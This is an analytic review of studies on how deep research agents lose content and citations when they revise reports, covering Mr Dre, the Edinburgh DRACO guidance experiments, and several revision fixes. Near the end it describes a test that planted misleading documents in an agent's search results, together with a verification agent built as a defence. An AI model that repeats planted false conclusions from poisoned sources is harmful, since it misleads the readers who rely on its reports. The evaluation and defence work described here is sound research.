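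LangChain's reports gained an average of 10.6 claims during self-reflection, but only 4.8 more claims had a citation and only 1.7 more had support. Supported claims therefore made up 16% of the net increase, compared with 44% of the first draft. The agent's coverage also rose, but unsourced claims can contribute to that gain because a criterion counts as covered whether or not the report gives a source for the content.

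LangChain's result depended on the questions. On Dr. Bench, the number of claims in its reports rose by 11.6 and the number of supported claims by 5.4, so the new material was about as well supported as the old. On ResearcherBench, the number of claims rose by 9.6, but the number of supported claims fell by 1.7.

After content requests, LangChain's total number of claims rose slightly, by 1.6, while cited claims fell by 5.5 and supported claims by 6.1. Groundedness fell more than faithfulness because the agent cited 47% of its claims, down from 58%.

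DR Tulu's average number of supported claims changed little, by between −1.6 and +1.8 depending on the request. After content requests, it added 3.8 citations per report, but the number of supported claims fell by 0.6.

### What averages can hide

These counts are net changes. If a report goes from 43 supported claims to 42, the agent may have dropped one claim, or it may have dropped 15 and added 14. DR Tulu's break rates suggest some turnover. After a content request, the agent weakened or deleted its coverage of 23.5% of the criteria it had covered, while its average number of supported claims hardly changed. Its citation scores are good evidence that the revised reports were about as well sourced as the drafts, but not that the same claims and sources survived.

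Percentages calculated from the average counts also differ from Chen and colleagues' scores, which are averages of each report's percentage. Suppose one report has 2 cited claims, both supported, and another has 40, of which 10 are supported. The average of the two faithfulness scores is 62.5%, but only 12 of the 42 claims, or 29%, are supported. Pooling the claims gives more weight to reports with many citations.

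For OpenAI's agent, the pooled counts imply that faithfulness fell about 21 points after a content request, from 70% to 50%, compared with the published average fall of 14.5 points. Both figures are correct, but pooling gives more weight to reports with more citations, while the published average weights every report equally. The pooled fall may be larger because the reports with the most citations lost the most support.

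The gap is largest for Sonar after self-reflection, where faithfulness is about 40% when calculated from the pooled counts but averages 13% in the published scores. The formula would divide by zero for a report without citations. The published average fits if Chen and colleagues scored such reports as zero, because 32% of reports at roughly 40% and 68% at zero average about 13%. Sonar's 61-point fall in faithfulness therefore combines missing citations with citations that do not support their claims.

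### Sources without markers

A report can lose its score even if it keeps its bibliography, as happened with the DeepSeek report mentioned earlier, whose revision listed 20 sources but had no markers in the text. In the fuller version of the example that Chen and colleagues printed in the conference paper, a passage in the draft describes how the model DeepSeek V3 divides work among specialised subnetworks, how much text it can process, and how later versions reduced the computation needed. Seven numbered citations follow the passage's final sentence.

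The user asked the agent to add more about a different model, R1, and its performance on creative tasks. The agent kept the section heading but replaced the passage about V3 with one about how R1 assigns work to subnetworks and hardware. None of the claims in the new passage has a citation marker. The agent also changed the source list, and the parts of the old and new lists that the paper prints have no sources in common.

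Mr Dre connects a claim to a page only through a marker or link in the text. A report that lists 20 sources but has no markers or links in its text gets a groundedness of zero, the same as a report with no sources.

The draft puts seven markers at the end of a long passage, and the program that extracts claims has to apply them either to the whole passage or only to its last sentence. It also processes each block of text separately. If a user asks for bullet points or more subheadings, the agent may split one paragraph into several blocks and leave the markers in the last one. The extractor could then treat the earlier claims as uncited, even though the agent deleted nothing. This may explain some of the decline after format requests, although a human reader of the new layout would face the same ambiguity.

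Mr Dre's presentation score does not penalise the loss of citations either. One of its ten questions is whether cross-references, including in-text citations, are consistent and unambiguous. If a report has none, the judge marks the question as not applicable and leaves it out of the average. Sonar's presentation scores rose after self-reflection even though most of its reports lost all their sources.

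### Citations over three revisions

Chen and colleagues also scored citations in the longer sessions, in which agents revised reports on 75 questions three times each. Each cell shows faithfulness, then groundedness, in percent.

| Agent | Request | First draft | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content | 74.6 / 37.7 | 52.3 / 23.8 | 51.9 / 24.5 | 46.2 / 20.2 |
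| Sonar | Content | 72.7 / 60.5 | 58.1 / 46.5 | 67.9 / 57.4 | 64.6 / 55.7 |
| LangChain | Content | 77.1 / 46.6 | 68.7 / 34.4 | 64.9 / 33.2 | 68.8 / 37.0 |
| DR Tulu | Content | 68.7 / 53.2 | 64.6 / 49.2 | 65.3 / 49.1 | 59.7 / 45.4 |
| OpenAI | Self-reflection | 74.6 / 37.7 | 63.3 / 29.6 | 65.5 / 29.4 | 67.4 / 26.4 |
| Sonar | Self-reflection | 72.7 / 60.5 | 16.5 / 12.6 | 13.8 / 10.5 | 15.0 / 10.6 |
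| LangChain | Self-reflection | 77.1 / 46.6 | 68.5 / 41.6 | 58.3 / 35.4 | 67.3 / 38.8 |
| DR Tulu | Self-reflection | 68.7 / 53.2 | 61.6 / 49.4 | 60.5 / 48.6 | 60.3 / 46.3 |

Every agent finished below its first draft on both scores. Chen and colleagues describe this as a decrease over turns, but the decline was not steady. In most rows, most of the loss came in the first revision. After content requests, Sonar then recovered about two-thirds of the faithfulness it had lost, but fell again later. For DR Tulu, by contrast, more than half of the loss after content requests came in the third revision.

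Three content requests improved coverage for OpenAI, LangChain and DR Tulu, but groundedness, the share of claims with a supporting source, fell over the same revisions. It dropped by 7.8 points for DR Tulu, 9.6 for LangChain and 17.5 for OpenAI, where it nearly halved.

Between the first and third passes of self-reflection, OpenAI's agent rose in faithfulness from 63.3% to 67.4% but fell in groundedness from 29.6% to 26.4%. The agent was probably providing citations for a smaller share of its text, so the rise in faithfulness did not mean that its sourcing was recovering.

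LangChain's second self-reflection lowered faithfulness by about 10 points, coverage by 7 and presentation by nearly 11, and the third pass restored most of each. A likely explanation for sourcing, content and layout scores all falling together is that some reports were badly damaged as a whole, for example cut short. The agent could have rebuilt those reports from its earlier drafts, which it still had. Sonar also had its earlier, fully cited drafts, but its citation scores did not recover.

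Combining several comments into one message helped citations less consistently than it helped coverage. DR Tulu's faithfulness was between 67.8% and 68.7% when a user named two to four missing items at once, compared with 59.7% after three separate requests. OpenAI's was between 55.0% and 58.1%, compared with 46.2%. Combining comments had no clear advantage for Sonar or LangChain.

### The test of a stronger OpenAI model

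In the ten-question test of o3-deep-research, self-reflection seemed to do almost no harm to content, with coverage up 0.5 points and a break rate of only 4.6%. But faithfulness fell from 59.0% to 37.3%, and groundedness fell from 24.1% to 12.6%.

| Request | Change in coverage | Change in faithfulness | Change in groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | +0.5 | −21.7 | −11.5 |
| Content | −11.3 | −4.6 | 0.0 |
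| Format | −2.4 | −14.3 | −9.7 |

A content request had nearly the opposite effect, with a large fall in coverage and no change in groundedness.

If one of the ten reports had average faithfulness and lost all its citations, the mean faithfulness would fall by about 6 points, so four such reports would be enough to explain the drop after self-reflection. The test can't show whether the larger model keeps citations better or worse than the smaller one, but it is an example of a more capable model whose content survived a revision while its sourcing got worse.

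### How far to trust the citation scores

A claim fails Mr Dre's support check if the cited page contradicts it, is about something else, or doesn't load. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which compares eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, scores these problems separately. One of its examples describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook. The link works and the textbook covers the topic, but it defines the series as an infinite sum. Mr Dre's judge distinguishes contradicted claims from those with insufficient evidence, but the published counts cover only supported claims, so readers can't tell whether revisions introduced errors, poorly matched sources or dead links.

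Dead links are common enough to matter. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to 100 research questions. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of 4,121 addresses did not open. The Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, had copies for about two-thirds of these, so those pages had once existed. It had no copy of the rest, 3.5% of all addresses, which the agent had probably invented. For Google's research agent, 18.5% of addresses did not open, including 13.3% that had no archived copy.

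If Mr Dre's reports contained dead links at similar rates, these could explain part of the low faithfulness of the first drafts. They are less likely to explain the decline after revision, because the same procedure scored both versions. For dead links alone to lower OpenAI's faithfulness by 14.5 points, their share would have to rise from about 10% to about 25% in a single revision, which would itself make the reports worse for readers.

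Pages that block automated visitors are a bigger problem for the comparison, because a reader can usually open them. In a second set of questions, Rao and colleagues found that 6.6% to 17.0% of addresses, depending on the model, blocked their program. Most belonged to academic publishers and research sites, and a check with a real browser engine found that 99.7% of such pages were live. Chen and colleagues fetched pages through a commercial service that may get past some of these blocks. When it can't, the claim counts as unsupported. An agent that replaced a blog post with a journal article during revision could therefore improve its sourcing and get a lower score.

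The page summaries add another source of error. The model that summarizes each page is given the report's claims, so a revision with different claims can produce a different summary of the same page. A claim that the agent copied unchanged, with its link intact, might pass in the draft and fail in the revision because the new summary omits the relevant sentence. These errors should occur in both directions, so they probably add noise more than they lower the average.

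The judge may be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers checked an LLM judge's verdicts on a different set of research reports. They agreed with it on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of claims, and on individual citations 75% of the time. When they disagreed about full support, the judge was more lenient 85% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% and 81% when they excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but Chen and colleagues report no such check.

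A lenient judge does not necessarily exaggerate the damage from revision. Let s be the true share of cited claims with support, f the share of unsupported claims that the judge wrongly accepts, and m the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. Then

measured faithfulness = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

If f and m are the same for the draft and the revision, a true change Δs appears as

measured change = (1 − m − f)Δs

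Suppose the judge accepts 25% of unsupported claims and rejects 5% of supported ones, both before and after revision. A true fall of 20 percentage points would then be measured as 14, so error rates that stay the same make the decline look smaller than it is. The risk is that the rates differ between versions, for example because a revision packs more detail into each claim or cites pages that the summariser handles badly.

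Groundedness also depends on how often an agent cites, since even a true claim lowers the score if it has no citation. In the first drafts, OpenAI's agent cited 46% of its claims, LangChain 58%, DR Tulu 74% and Sonar 82%. Even if every citation had supported its claim, groundedness could have reached only about these levels. So OpenAI's low score of 34.6% does not mean that two-thirds of its claims were wrong or lacked evidence anywhere.

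These problems make small changes, such as DR Tulu's, hard to interpret. They can't explain Sonar's results after self-reflection, because 68% of its revised reports have no citations, which can be verified without a judge. For OpenAI and LangChain, the strongest evidence is the drop in the number of cited claims, since counting them doesn't require opening pages or judging support. After content requests, that number fell by 22% for OpenAI and 15% for LangChain. It is less certain how many of the remaining citations stopped supporting their claims.

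## The Edinburgh test of self-reflection and research guidance

The simulated users in Mr Dre asked for a missing item or a change of format. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents advice about their research, such as which topics to investigate further and what kinds of sources to use. The first revision with this guidance raised the average score by 8 to 15 points out of 100, depending on the model. The second revision raised one model's score by 4 points, barely changed another's and lowered the third's by 5.

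### Tasks and scoring

The tasks come from *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's research agent. Its creators started with 1,000 requests from users who had reacted badly to an answer, then had language models remove personal details and make the requests more specific. The models expanded a short query about deepfake detection, for example, into a paragraph-long request for benchmark figures, peer-reviewed papers and the main provisions of relevant laws. The Edinburgh team drew 50 of these tasks at random, keeping the same mix of subjects.

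Each task has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no criteria, which specialists such as doctors, lawyers and financial analysts wrote with help from a language model.

| Group | Criteria in the 50 tasks | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 1,052 | Specific facts that the report must state correctly |
| Breadth and depth | 418 | Synthesis of sources, trade-offs, practical advice |
| Presentation | 274 | Structure, terminology, readability, objective tone |
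| Citation quality | 254 | Citations to primary source documents |

About a tenth of DRACO's criteria describe mistakes and have negative weights. A report that makes the mistake "meets" the criterion and loses points:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

The score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100%. A positive criterion has a weight of at most 20, while dangerous medical advice can carry a penalty of 500, so one serious mistake can outweigh many small improvements. GPT-4.1's three medical reports satisfied four more criteria after their second guided revision than before it, yet their average score fell by 15.6 points, probably because of a heavy penalty. Counts of satisfied criteria are therefore a useful check on the scores.

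The regression rate is the share of previously satisfied criteria that a revision no longer satisfies. Unlike Mr Dre's break rate, it doesn't include partial losses. The incorporation rate covers everything missing from the report, whether or not the feedback mentioned it, so this study's incorporation rates of 35% to 40% are not comparable with the 90% in Mr Dre.

GPT-5.2 judged the reports. In *DRACO*'s comparison of judges, GPT-5.2 scored the same systems 15 to 24 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro, but the ranking of the research agents was stable. The changes between versions are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

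### How the guidance works

Sabharwal and colleagues ran LangChain Open Deep Research, an agent that Chen and colleagues had also tested, with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One component plans the research, another divides it into subtasks, several others search the web in parallel, and a final one writes the report. The agent repeats this whole process on every revision pass and writes the report from scratch.

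In the Edinburgh test, the agent receives only the question, its latest report and the latest feedback, whereas agents in Mr Dre also had all their earlier drafts. If the agent drops a fact from the second version, it can't reread the first to recover that fact for the third. The prompt instructs it to address the gaps while "retaining everything else from your previous report that remains valid."

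The team calls its method for producing the guidance Research Gap Inference. It works as follows:

1. The judge scores the report on every criterion and briefly explains each verdict.
2. A structured summary lists the passed and failed criteria for facts and analysis, with the judge's explanations for the failures. It marks cases where the report made a mistake instead of leaving something out. It also includes the citation criteria, as clues to why facts are missing, but omits presentation.
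3. GPT-4.1 groups related criteria by topic and compares passes with failures. If a report covers a topic in general but fails on several details, the agent probably didn't research that topic deeply enough.
4. GPT-4.1 then writes advice on two or three themes. The instructions forbid it to supply correct answers or figures, name documents to cite, or repeat the judge's explanations.

The agent sees only the advice, but GPT-4.1 writes it knowing which of the experts' criteria the report failed. This is less information than the correct answers that Huang and colleagues used to stop their correction loop, though a real user would need to know the subject well to give similar advice.

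The study also didn't compare guidance about the research process with a list of missing items or with general research advice of the same length, so the results can't show that this guidance works better than other informative feedback.

### More research without better reports

For self-reflection, the agents received the same one-sentence instruction as in Mr Dre. The surrounding prompt presented it as feedback that identified gaps in their report, although the instruction identified none.

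| Model | Searches per report | Pages visited | Criteria gained | Criteria lost | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.5 → 5.3 | 110.5 → 117.0 | 174 | 112 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 → 7.2 | 96.4 → 120.5 | 158 | 145 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.4 → 32.3 | 262.9 → 378.6 | 199 | 198 | −0.5 |

DeepSeek ran 38% more searches, wrote 42% more words and added 37% more citations than in its first drafts, but in total it satisfied just one more of the 1,998 criteria. Sabharwal and colleagues conclude that additional effort doesn't help if the agent can't identify where its report is weak.

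DeepSeek's revisions gained about as many criteria as they lost. They satisfied 26% of the 760 criteria that its first drafts had missed and lost 16% of the 1,238 that the drafts had satisfied, which is about 200 criteria in each case. The revised reports satisfied 28 more criteria for breadth and depth but 18 fewer for factual accuracy, so they were longer and contained more analysis but fewer of the required facts.

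GPT-4.1-mini did better, gaining about three criteria for every two it lost. The same agent and model had also improved coverage slightly after self-reflection in Mr Dre. The Edinburgh team describes the overall improvement as negligible, which fits the other two models better than GPT-4.1-mini.

### Two rounds of guidance

The next table shows the average score for each guided revision, with the change from the previous version in brackets, and the number of criteria gained and lost.

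| Model | First draft | After one revision | After two | Gained / lost in the first | Gained / lost in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 53.1 (+15.4) | 54.5 (+1.3) | 393 / 126 | 237 / 211 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 56.2 (+11.4) | 51.2 (−5.0) | 374 / 166 | 219 / 281 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 65.4 (+8.2) | 69.4 (+4.0) | 301 / 166 | 197 / 123 |

In the first guided revision, the agents gained far more criteria than they had through self-reflection, but lost about as many as they had before. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 lost slightly more, while DeepSeek lost fewer. Guidance therefore helped mainly by directing the agents to missing material, and did little to preserve what they already had.

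Scores for breadth and depth rose the most, by 16 to 30 points, and factual accuracy rose by 8 to 14. Presentation, which the guidance didn't cover, improved for GPT-4.1-mini and got worse for the other two models.

The next table shows the break-even share of criteria for the second revision, calculated with the formula from the puzzle experiments, g/(g + l). Reports that already satisfy more than this share lose more criteria than they gain.

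| Model | Gained (g) | Lost (l) | Break-even | Satisfied beforehand | Net change in criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.5% | 18.6% | 59.6% | 56.8% | +26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2% | 23.6% | 53.5% | 59.7% | −62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.5% | 9.0% | 77.9% | 68.7% | +74 |

The break-even points come from the same results they describe, so they aren't predictions, but they distinguish two reasons why a second revision can fail. The two GPT models found missing material at almost the same rate, and GPT-4.1 did worse because it lost more and started with more material that could be lost. DeepSeek started with the most of the three but kept nearly all of it.

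GPT-4.1-mini's gain of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. Of its 50 reports, 27 improved by an average of 9.4 points and 19 got worse by an average of 9.8. For GPT-4.1, 21 reports improved by an average of 8.2 points and 27 got worse by an average of 15.6.

Sabharwal and colleagues suggest that a second revision helps mainly when a report still has a lot of room to improve. GPT-4.1's reports that improved had averaged 44.7 beforehand, compared with 66.2 for those that got worse. For GPT-4.1-mini, the averages were 45.5 and 60.9. This may be true, but chance produces the same pattern, because a report that scored high partly through luck will tend to score lower next time. If r is the correlation between the scores before and after a revision, and both sets are equally spread out, then the correlation between the earlier score and the change is

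−√((1 − r)/2)

For GPT-4.1, the researchers found a correlation of −0.50. By this formula, r = 0.5 would produce that correlation even if revision had no special effect on strong reports.

The abstract of *Multi-turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* concludes that the gains "do not compound over subsequent turns", which describes the GPT models better than DeepSeek. An earlier version of the abstract, on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, has the same conclusion but refers to "both models". The team apparently added DeepSeek later and kept the conclusion.

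### How much of the old report survived

To explain why DeepSeek lost so little in the second guided revision, the Edinburgh team measured how much of each report reappeared in the next version. They calculated the share of cited addresses that reappeared, called citation retention, and the share of five-word and seven-word sequences that reappeared.

| Model | Citations kept | Five-word sequences kept | Seven-word sequences kept | Satisfied criteria lost |
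|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% | 9.0% |

All three models had been told to keep valid material, but GPT-4.1 wrote an almost entirely new report. Its second versions had an average of 32 citations, and it kept about nine of them. The third versions had 30, so most of their sources were new.

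A new source may be better than the one it replaces, and a reworded sentence can keep its content. But an agent that starts again has to find every fact a second time.

The three models rank in the same order on every measure, and those that kept more text and citations lost fewer satisfied criteria. This is an association between three models, though, and they differ in other ways. DeepSeek's reports had about 9,300 words before this revision, compared with 2,550 for each GPT model. A longer report has more room to repeat a fact, so losing one mention matters less. DeepSeek also ran about four times as many searches, which could have helped it find the same facts again.

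After self-reflection, DeepSeek lost 16.0% of the criteria it had satisfied, more than GPT-4.1 (14.7%) or GPT-4.1-mini (12.9%). Sabharwal and colleagues give retention figures only for the second guided revision, so it isn't clear whether DeepSeek also kept less of its text during self-reflection. A stronger test would have the same model revise the same reports while varying how much of the old text it must keep.

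DeepSeek needed more computing than the GPT models. In the second guided revision, it averaged 4.0 million input tokens per report, compared with 1.3 million for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.0 million for GPT-4.1. It took 683 seconds, while the GPT models took 328 and 289. The difference in listed cost was smaller, at $51 for DeepSeek and $43 for GPT-4.1, presumably because DeepSeek charges less per token.

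The Edinburgh team treats this extra computing as necessary for preserving content. The figures give only limited support for that, because DeepSeek already used 2.6 million input tokens for a first draft, when it had nothing to preserve. Between the first and second guided revisions, its token use rose by only 5%, while its regression rate fell from 13.4% to 9.0%. It ran slightly more searches in the second revision but visited far fewer different pages (369 instead of 631), which is consistent with greater reliance on its existing sources.

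### A report that improved and one that got worse

Both of the study's detailed examples are first guided revisions by GPT-4.1. In one, the agent had to write about deepfake detection since 2022, including technical methods, performance outside the laboratory, ethical concerns and regulation. Its first draft, which scored 50.0, covered the right topics but contained few specific methods, laws or figures.

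The guidance was to include concrete detection systems from peer-reviewed sources, the exact titles and provisions of laws, and figures for how much performance drops in real use. The agent found the formal identifier of the EU's AI Act, the obligations in its Article 50 and an August 2026 compliance date. It added methods that analyse audio, either alone or together with images. It also reported that detectors' AUC, a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake material, falls by 45% to 50% between benchmarks and real use. The score rose to 79.0.

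The agent also dropped a statistic in the first draft on how deepfake harm differs by gender. The guidance did not cover the ethics part of the report, so a reader who checked only the three requested improvements would have missed the loss. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of loss outside the scope of the request after content requests.

The other example is a financial analysis of CME Group, which operates derivatives exchanges. The task was to compare its operating cash flow in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, calculate its total debt and liquidity, and assess its refinancing risk. The first draft scored only 14.0 because the agent used annual figures from third-party websites instead of the company's quarterly filings.

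The agent's guidance was to use the quarterly filings, the full list of the company's fixed-rate notes (a form of debt) and all its available credit. The agent found some of this, including the operating cash flow for the first quarter of 2024 ($892.7 million) and a note missing from the first draft. But it declared the 2025 figure unavailable, so it could no longer calculate the growth between the two quarters or anything else that depended on that figure. Its score for breadth and depth fell from 28.6 to zero.

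The revision also changed the correct net income for the first quarter of 2024 to an incorrect figure and dropped a correctly listed $500 million note due in 2028 from the list of debts. Any total based on the new list would be too low. Because 2028 was the earliest year any of the notes came due, the omission would also make the average maturity look longer and the refinancing risk look lower. A single omission can therefore make a report's conclusions false even if every remaining entry is correct.

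The overall score fell to 10.1. Sabharwal and colleagues attribute this to the agent failing to retrieve the evidence it needed. Finance tasks were difficult for all three models, which met only 21% to 25% of the missing criteria on those tasks in their first guided revisions, compared with 35% to 40% overall. But poor retrieval doesn't fully explain the two new errors, since the correct net income and the note missing from the revision were both in the report the agent was revising.

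### Why citation quality rose here and fell in Mr Dre

After one guided revision, citation quality scores rose by 10.3 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 8.2 for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 for DeepSeek. In Mr Dre, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that the same LangChain agent with GPT-4.1-mini became less faithful to its sources after every kind of request.

The two studies measured different things. DRACO's citation criteria concern whether a report uses suitable sources, especially primary documents. The judge marks each criterion from the report, and neither study that uses DRACO describes the judge opening the cited pages. Mr Dre fetches the cited pages and compares them with each claim, but gives no extra credit for a primary source.

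Suppose a report states that a legal duty applies from a certain date, and a criterion requires a citation to the official text of the law. The two methods could give opposite results for the same citation.

| What the report cites | Suitable source? | Does the page support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A news article that gives the same date | No | Yes |
| The official text, which gives the same date | Yes | Yes |
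| The official text, which gives a different date | Yes | No |

If an agent replaced the news article with the official text but got the date wrong, its citation quality score would rise in DRACO, but its citation faithfulness score would fall in Mr Dre. DRACO might penalise the wrong date under factual accuracy, but only if one of its criteria covers the date.

The Edinburgh team suggests that citation quality rose as a side effect, because the agents consulted better sources while looking for missing facts. But the guidance probably also improved citations directly. GPT-4.1 saw the citation criteria when it wrote the guidance, and in both published examples it told the agent to use primary or official documents.

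Differences in feedback don't fully explain the contrast. When prompted with the same self-reflection sentence, GPT-4.1-mini's citation quality rose by 3.4 points in DRACO, while its faithfulness fell in Mr Dre. The DRACO change is small, a net gain of 10 out of 254 criteria, and the two studies used different tasks. The difference in measurement is a likely explanation, but nobody has tested it by applying both measures to the same revised reports.

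DRACO's citation score can reveal little about changes in sourcing. In its second guided revision, the GPT-4.1 agent dropped nearly three-quarters of the URLs it had cited, but its citation score rose by 2.8 points and it met only three fewer citation criteria.

The reports also grew faster than their citation counts. In the first guided revision, citations per 1,000 words, calculated from the average counts, fell from 9.6 to 8.6 for GPT-4.1-mini, from 13.4 to 12.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 8.4 to 7.0 for DeepSeek. This decline is compatible with the dilution that Chen and colleagues observed, but it doesn't prove that more claims lacked sources, because one citation can support several claims.

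DRACO's factual criteria don't fill this gap. They check whether a report contains facts that experts considered important, which is closer to a test of truth than Mr Dre's comparison with cited pages. But they cover only about 21 facts per task, and very few penalise false statements. DeepSeek's reports grew by about 3,500 words in the first guided revision, and most of the new claims could be false or unsourced without affecting the score.

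## Attempts to revise without losing support

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of making research agents revise more carefully. Both preserved more of the reports' content, but they also made the remaining citations less reliable when users asked OpenAI's agent for missing content.

### An edit plan and a separate reviser

The first fix turns the user's comment into an edit plan. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the report and the comment, then writes a list of deletions, insertions and modifications. Each entry names a section and quotes up to 18 words from the report to mark where the edit goes. The plan describes what each edit should contain, and the research agent supplies the facts. A fixed instruction after the plan limits the agent to the listed edits and forbids it to rewrite whole sections.

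The second fix used a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, for the revision. It is a fairly small open model from Alibaba that follows instructions well. The model received the question, the report and the comment, but not the pages the original agent had read, and it could search Google up to ten times. Its prompt was to address the comment locally "without making any changes to other parts."

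The instructions for both fixes called for local edits, but neither fix enforced them. The agent or reviser still had to write out the whole report again. The instructions also didn't mention citations.

Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu on the 75 questions from the longer sessions, with one revision each. The table shows the break rate in percent and the other changes from the first draft in percentage points.

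| Agent and request | Fix | Break rate | Coverage | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | None | 29.6 | −3.7 | −22.2 | −13.9 |
| | Edit plan | 16.1 | +2.2 | −26.3 | −13.8 |
| | Reviser | 10.7 | +5.1 | −30.4 | −9.4 |
| OpenAI, format | None | 19.1 | −4.5 | −19.9 | −12.6 |
| | Edit plan | 14.5 | −3.7 | −31.7 | −17.3 |
| | Reviser | 16.8 | −3.1 | −16.3 | −11.9 |
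| DR Tulu, content | None | 25.6 | +0.6 | −4.1 | −4.0 |
| | Edit plan | 14.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| | Reviser | 9.5 | +5.8 | −8.4 | −11.3 |
| DR Tulu, format | None | 13.1 | −0.9 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| | Edit plan | 12.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| | Reviser | 12.6 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −20.1 |

After content requests, the reviser raised coverage by 5 to 6 points, about what an agent would gain by adding the one requested item and losing nothing. The reviser still broke about a tenth of the previously covered criteria, so it must also have improved some that the user didn't mention. Both fixes helped much less with format requests.

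For OpenAI's agent, the reviser caused the largest fall in citation faithfulness after content requests but the smallest fall in groundedness, apparently because it cited sources for more claims. Dividing groundedness by faithfulness gives a rough estimate of the share of claims with a citation, which was about 51% in the first drafts, 45% after the agent's own revisions and 64% after the reviser's work. However, the pages the reviser cited supported only 44% of cited claims, down from 75% in the drafts.

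An edit plan can also improve citations, as it did for DR Tulu after content requests. Both citation scores rose by about a point with the plan and fell by about four points without it. This was the only combination in which coverage, faithfulness and groundedness all improved.

The reviser did much worse with DR Tulu's reports after format requests. Coverage of the required content and the faithfulness of the remaining citations hardly changed, but groundedness fell by 20.1 points. The same rough calculation suggests that the share of claims with a citation fell from 77% to 49%. The extraction program's difficulty with new layouts is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because groundedness rose slightly when DR Tulu carried out format requests itself.

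Keeping a report's content and keeping its sources are therefore separate problems. After content requests, the reviser had the lowest break rate for both agents but also the largest loss of faithfulness, so a developer who measured only content would have considered the reviser a clear success.

The smaller differences may be noise, since Chen and colleagues ran no significance tests on the fixes. The reviser also differs from the original agents in both its model and its procedure, so the experiment can't show which of these preserved content. They conclude that changes at the time of use can't fully solve the problem and that agents probably need different training or software. Their two fixes support only part of that conclusion, because they didn't test an instruction to preserve citations or a program that applies the edits and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

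### Revision guided by evidence

Another approach is to look for evidence before changing a claim. An early example is *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022). A model writes questions about the claims in a text, and a search engine looks for pages that answer them. The model then compares the evidence with the text and makes small edits where they disagree. Gao and colleagues scored both how well the evidence supported the revised text and how much of the original text remained, because a method could otherwise score well by deleting everything that was hard to support. Rao and colleagues point out that *RARR* assumes supporting evidence exists.

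*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar procedure without a search engine. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers them, and then revises the draft. In some versions, it answers the questions without seeing the draft, which makes it less likely to repeat a mistake. This procedure can remove false claims, but it doesn't give the remaining claims a source, because the model answers from memory.

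Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested a check on finished research reports. They first placed documents that argued for a false conclusion among an agent's search results. After the agent had written its report, a second agent running on the same underlying model checked and revised it as follows:

1. It identifies the claims that matter for the report's conclusions.
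2. It searches for evidence on each claim.
3. It leaves a claim unchanged if the evidence supports it, and corrects the claim if the evidence contradicts it.
4. If the evidence does neither, it qualifies or removes the claim.
5. It keeps the report's original structure.

Zhu and colleagues ran this check on DeerFlow, an open-source research agent from ByteDance, with 100 questions and three underlying models. Without the check, 60% to 76% of the reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. With it, 20% to 58% did. The weakest result was for Intern-S1-Pro, where the rate fell from 76% to 58%. The measurement seems reliable, since the automatic judge agreed with human labels on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

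Unlike Mr Dre's citation scores, this test measures whether a claim is false. Zhu and colleagues checked every planted conclusion against authoritative sources and confirmed it was false. The planted documents supported those conclusions, so a report that cited them could have scored well on citation faithfulness.

The second agent could look for other evidence, but it searched the same collection, including the planted documents. It could therefore find a misleading document again and accept it as confirmation. Zhu and colleagues raise this as a possible reason their defences sometimes failed.

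The researchers also didn't measure how the check changed each report's coverage or citations, only whether the report endorsed one false conclusion. The rule for inconclusive evidence could weaken or delete a true claim if the search missed the right page. Running the check on reports from agents that had seen no planted documents would show how often this happens.

### Questions as feedback

In *RARR* and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the checker has to find its own evidence. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an easier case, in which a model revises a summary with the complete source document available. Its system turns the differences between the summary and the document into specific feedback.

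To find missing content, a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document's main points and tries to answer them from the summary alone. The coverage score is the share it can answer, and the unanswered questions become the feedback for the next revision. Mr Dre measures coverage differently, using experts' criteria.

To find errors, the model works in the other direction. It writes 4 to 10 questions that the summary answers, then answers the same questions from the document. A program compares each pair of answers and gives it a similarity score sᵢ between 0 and 1. For n questions, the consistency score is

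consistency = (1/n) Σ sᵢ, counting only pairs with sᵢ > 0.6

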